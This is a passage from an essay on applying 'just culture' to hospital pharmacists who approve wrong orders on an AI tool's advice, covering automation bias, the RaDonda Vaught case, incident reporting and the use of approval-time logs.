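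The usual version of just culture separates three kinds of behaviour. A slip is unintended, as when a pharmacist misreads "hydralazine" as "hydroxyzine". The hospital should support that person and make the two names easier to tell apart. A risky shortcut is a choice whose danger the person doesn't recognise or believes is justified. A pharmacist might stop reading orders that have no alerts because everyone skips them to keep up with the queue. The hospital should coach that person and remove the reason for the shortcut, which here is probably the workload. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious and unjustifiable risk. A pharmacist who had read a warning that the tool confuses these two drugs, had time to check, and approved the orders unread would deserve discipline.

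Someone who accepts bad advice from an AI tool has usually made a slip or taken a shortcut. Automation bias affects even trained and experienced people, so being misled isn't evidence of recklessness. An employer can test whether colleagues would have done the same. If a hospital pharmacist approved a wrong order on an AI tool's advice, the hospital could put a fictional copy of the order into the queues of ten other pharmacists, on the same screen and at the same pace. If six approve it, disciplining the first pharmacist won't protect the next patient. If all ten stop it, the hospital has more reason to review the first pharmacist's work, though one miss still doesn't prove carelessness.

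The test also helps separate the acts within a single event. RaDonda Vaught, the nurse whose patient died after she injected the wrong drug, had used the medication cabinet's override. According to the non-profit newsroom KFF Health News, a former colleague testified at her trial that all the hospital's nurses were experiencing delays at the cabinets and could use overrides to get around them. The hospital has never confirmed or denied that this was widespread. If it was, the override was a shared shortcut that the hospital should have dealt with. Her failure to read the vial was a separate act, and colleagues' use of overrides doesn't excuse it.

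One objection to just culture is that the managers who classify the behaviour may also have set the workload, which gives them an interest in blaming a reckless pharmacist rather than the workload. People also judge the same act more harshly when it leads to a broken hip than when someone catches it in time. A hospital could reduce both problems by asking someone from another department to classify the act without knowing what happened to the patient.

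Patients may object for a different reason, since "the system failed" can sound as if nobody will answer for their injury. Just culture gives the hospital a duty to change something, and patients can reasonably ask what will change. It doesn't settle who pays compensation or what a regulator does.

### Reporting and the fear of blame

ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access, and surge in preventable* (2026) lists a culture of blame among the year's ten main concerns for patient safety, because it discourages staff from reporting. Kaiser Health News' *Why nurses are raging and quitting after the RaDonda Vaught verdict* reports that Vaught's conviction alarmed many nurses and that more than 8,200 people had joined a Facebook group planning a protest at her sentencing. This is stronger evidence of anger than of any change in reporting. But a pharmacist who expects punishment has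 an obvious reason to correct a wrong order without reporting it, especially if the patient never took the drug.

Hospitals have similar fears. Erlanger prepared a written statement about Sentri7 but never released it. In March its spokesperson told reporters that the legal team was debating whether to discuss it. Erlanger's silence may have protected it, but it left hundreds of other hospitals that use the company's software without an explanation to act on.

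David Rastall, an AI researcher at Johns Hopkins, wants AI errors to become "very transparent and public". But confidential systems such as ECRI's will probably attract more reports, because the person reporting risks less. The two aims are partly compatible, because an investigator can publish the product, the version, the circumstances and the remedy without naming the hospital or the pharmacist. A warning that version 4.2 of an order-entry tool sometimes turns hydroxyzine into hydralazine is all that another pharmacy needs. Patients of the unnamed hospital can't tell from the warning that it concerns them, so the hospital still has to find and tell them itself.

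Logs make this balance harder to keep. The same record shows what the pharmacist saw and that she approved the order in four seconds. If managers use those timings to rank staff, pharmacists may leave each order open for 20 seconds while doing something else, and the log will no longer show who actually checked. A hospital could let only the people investigating a particular incident see individual timings, and give managers department-wide figures, which would still show whether orders are typically approved in four seconds.
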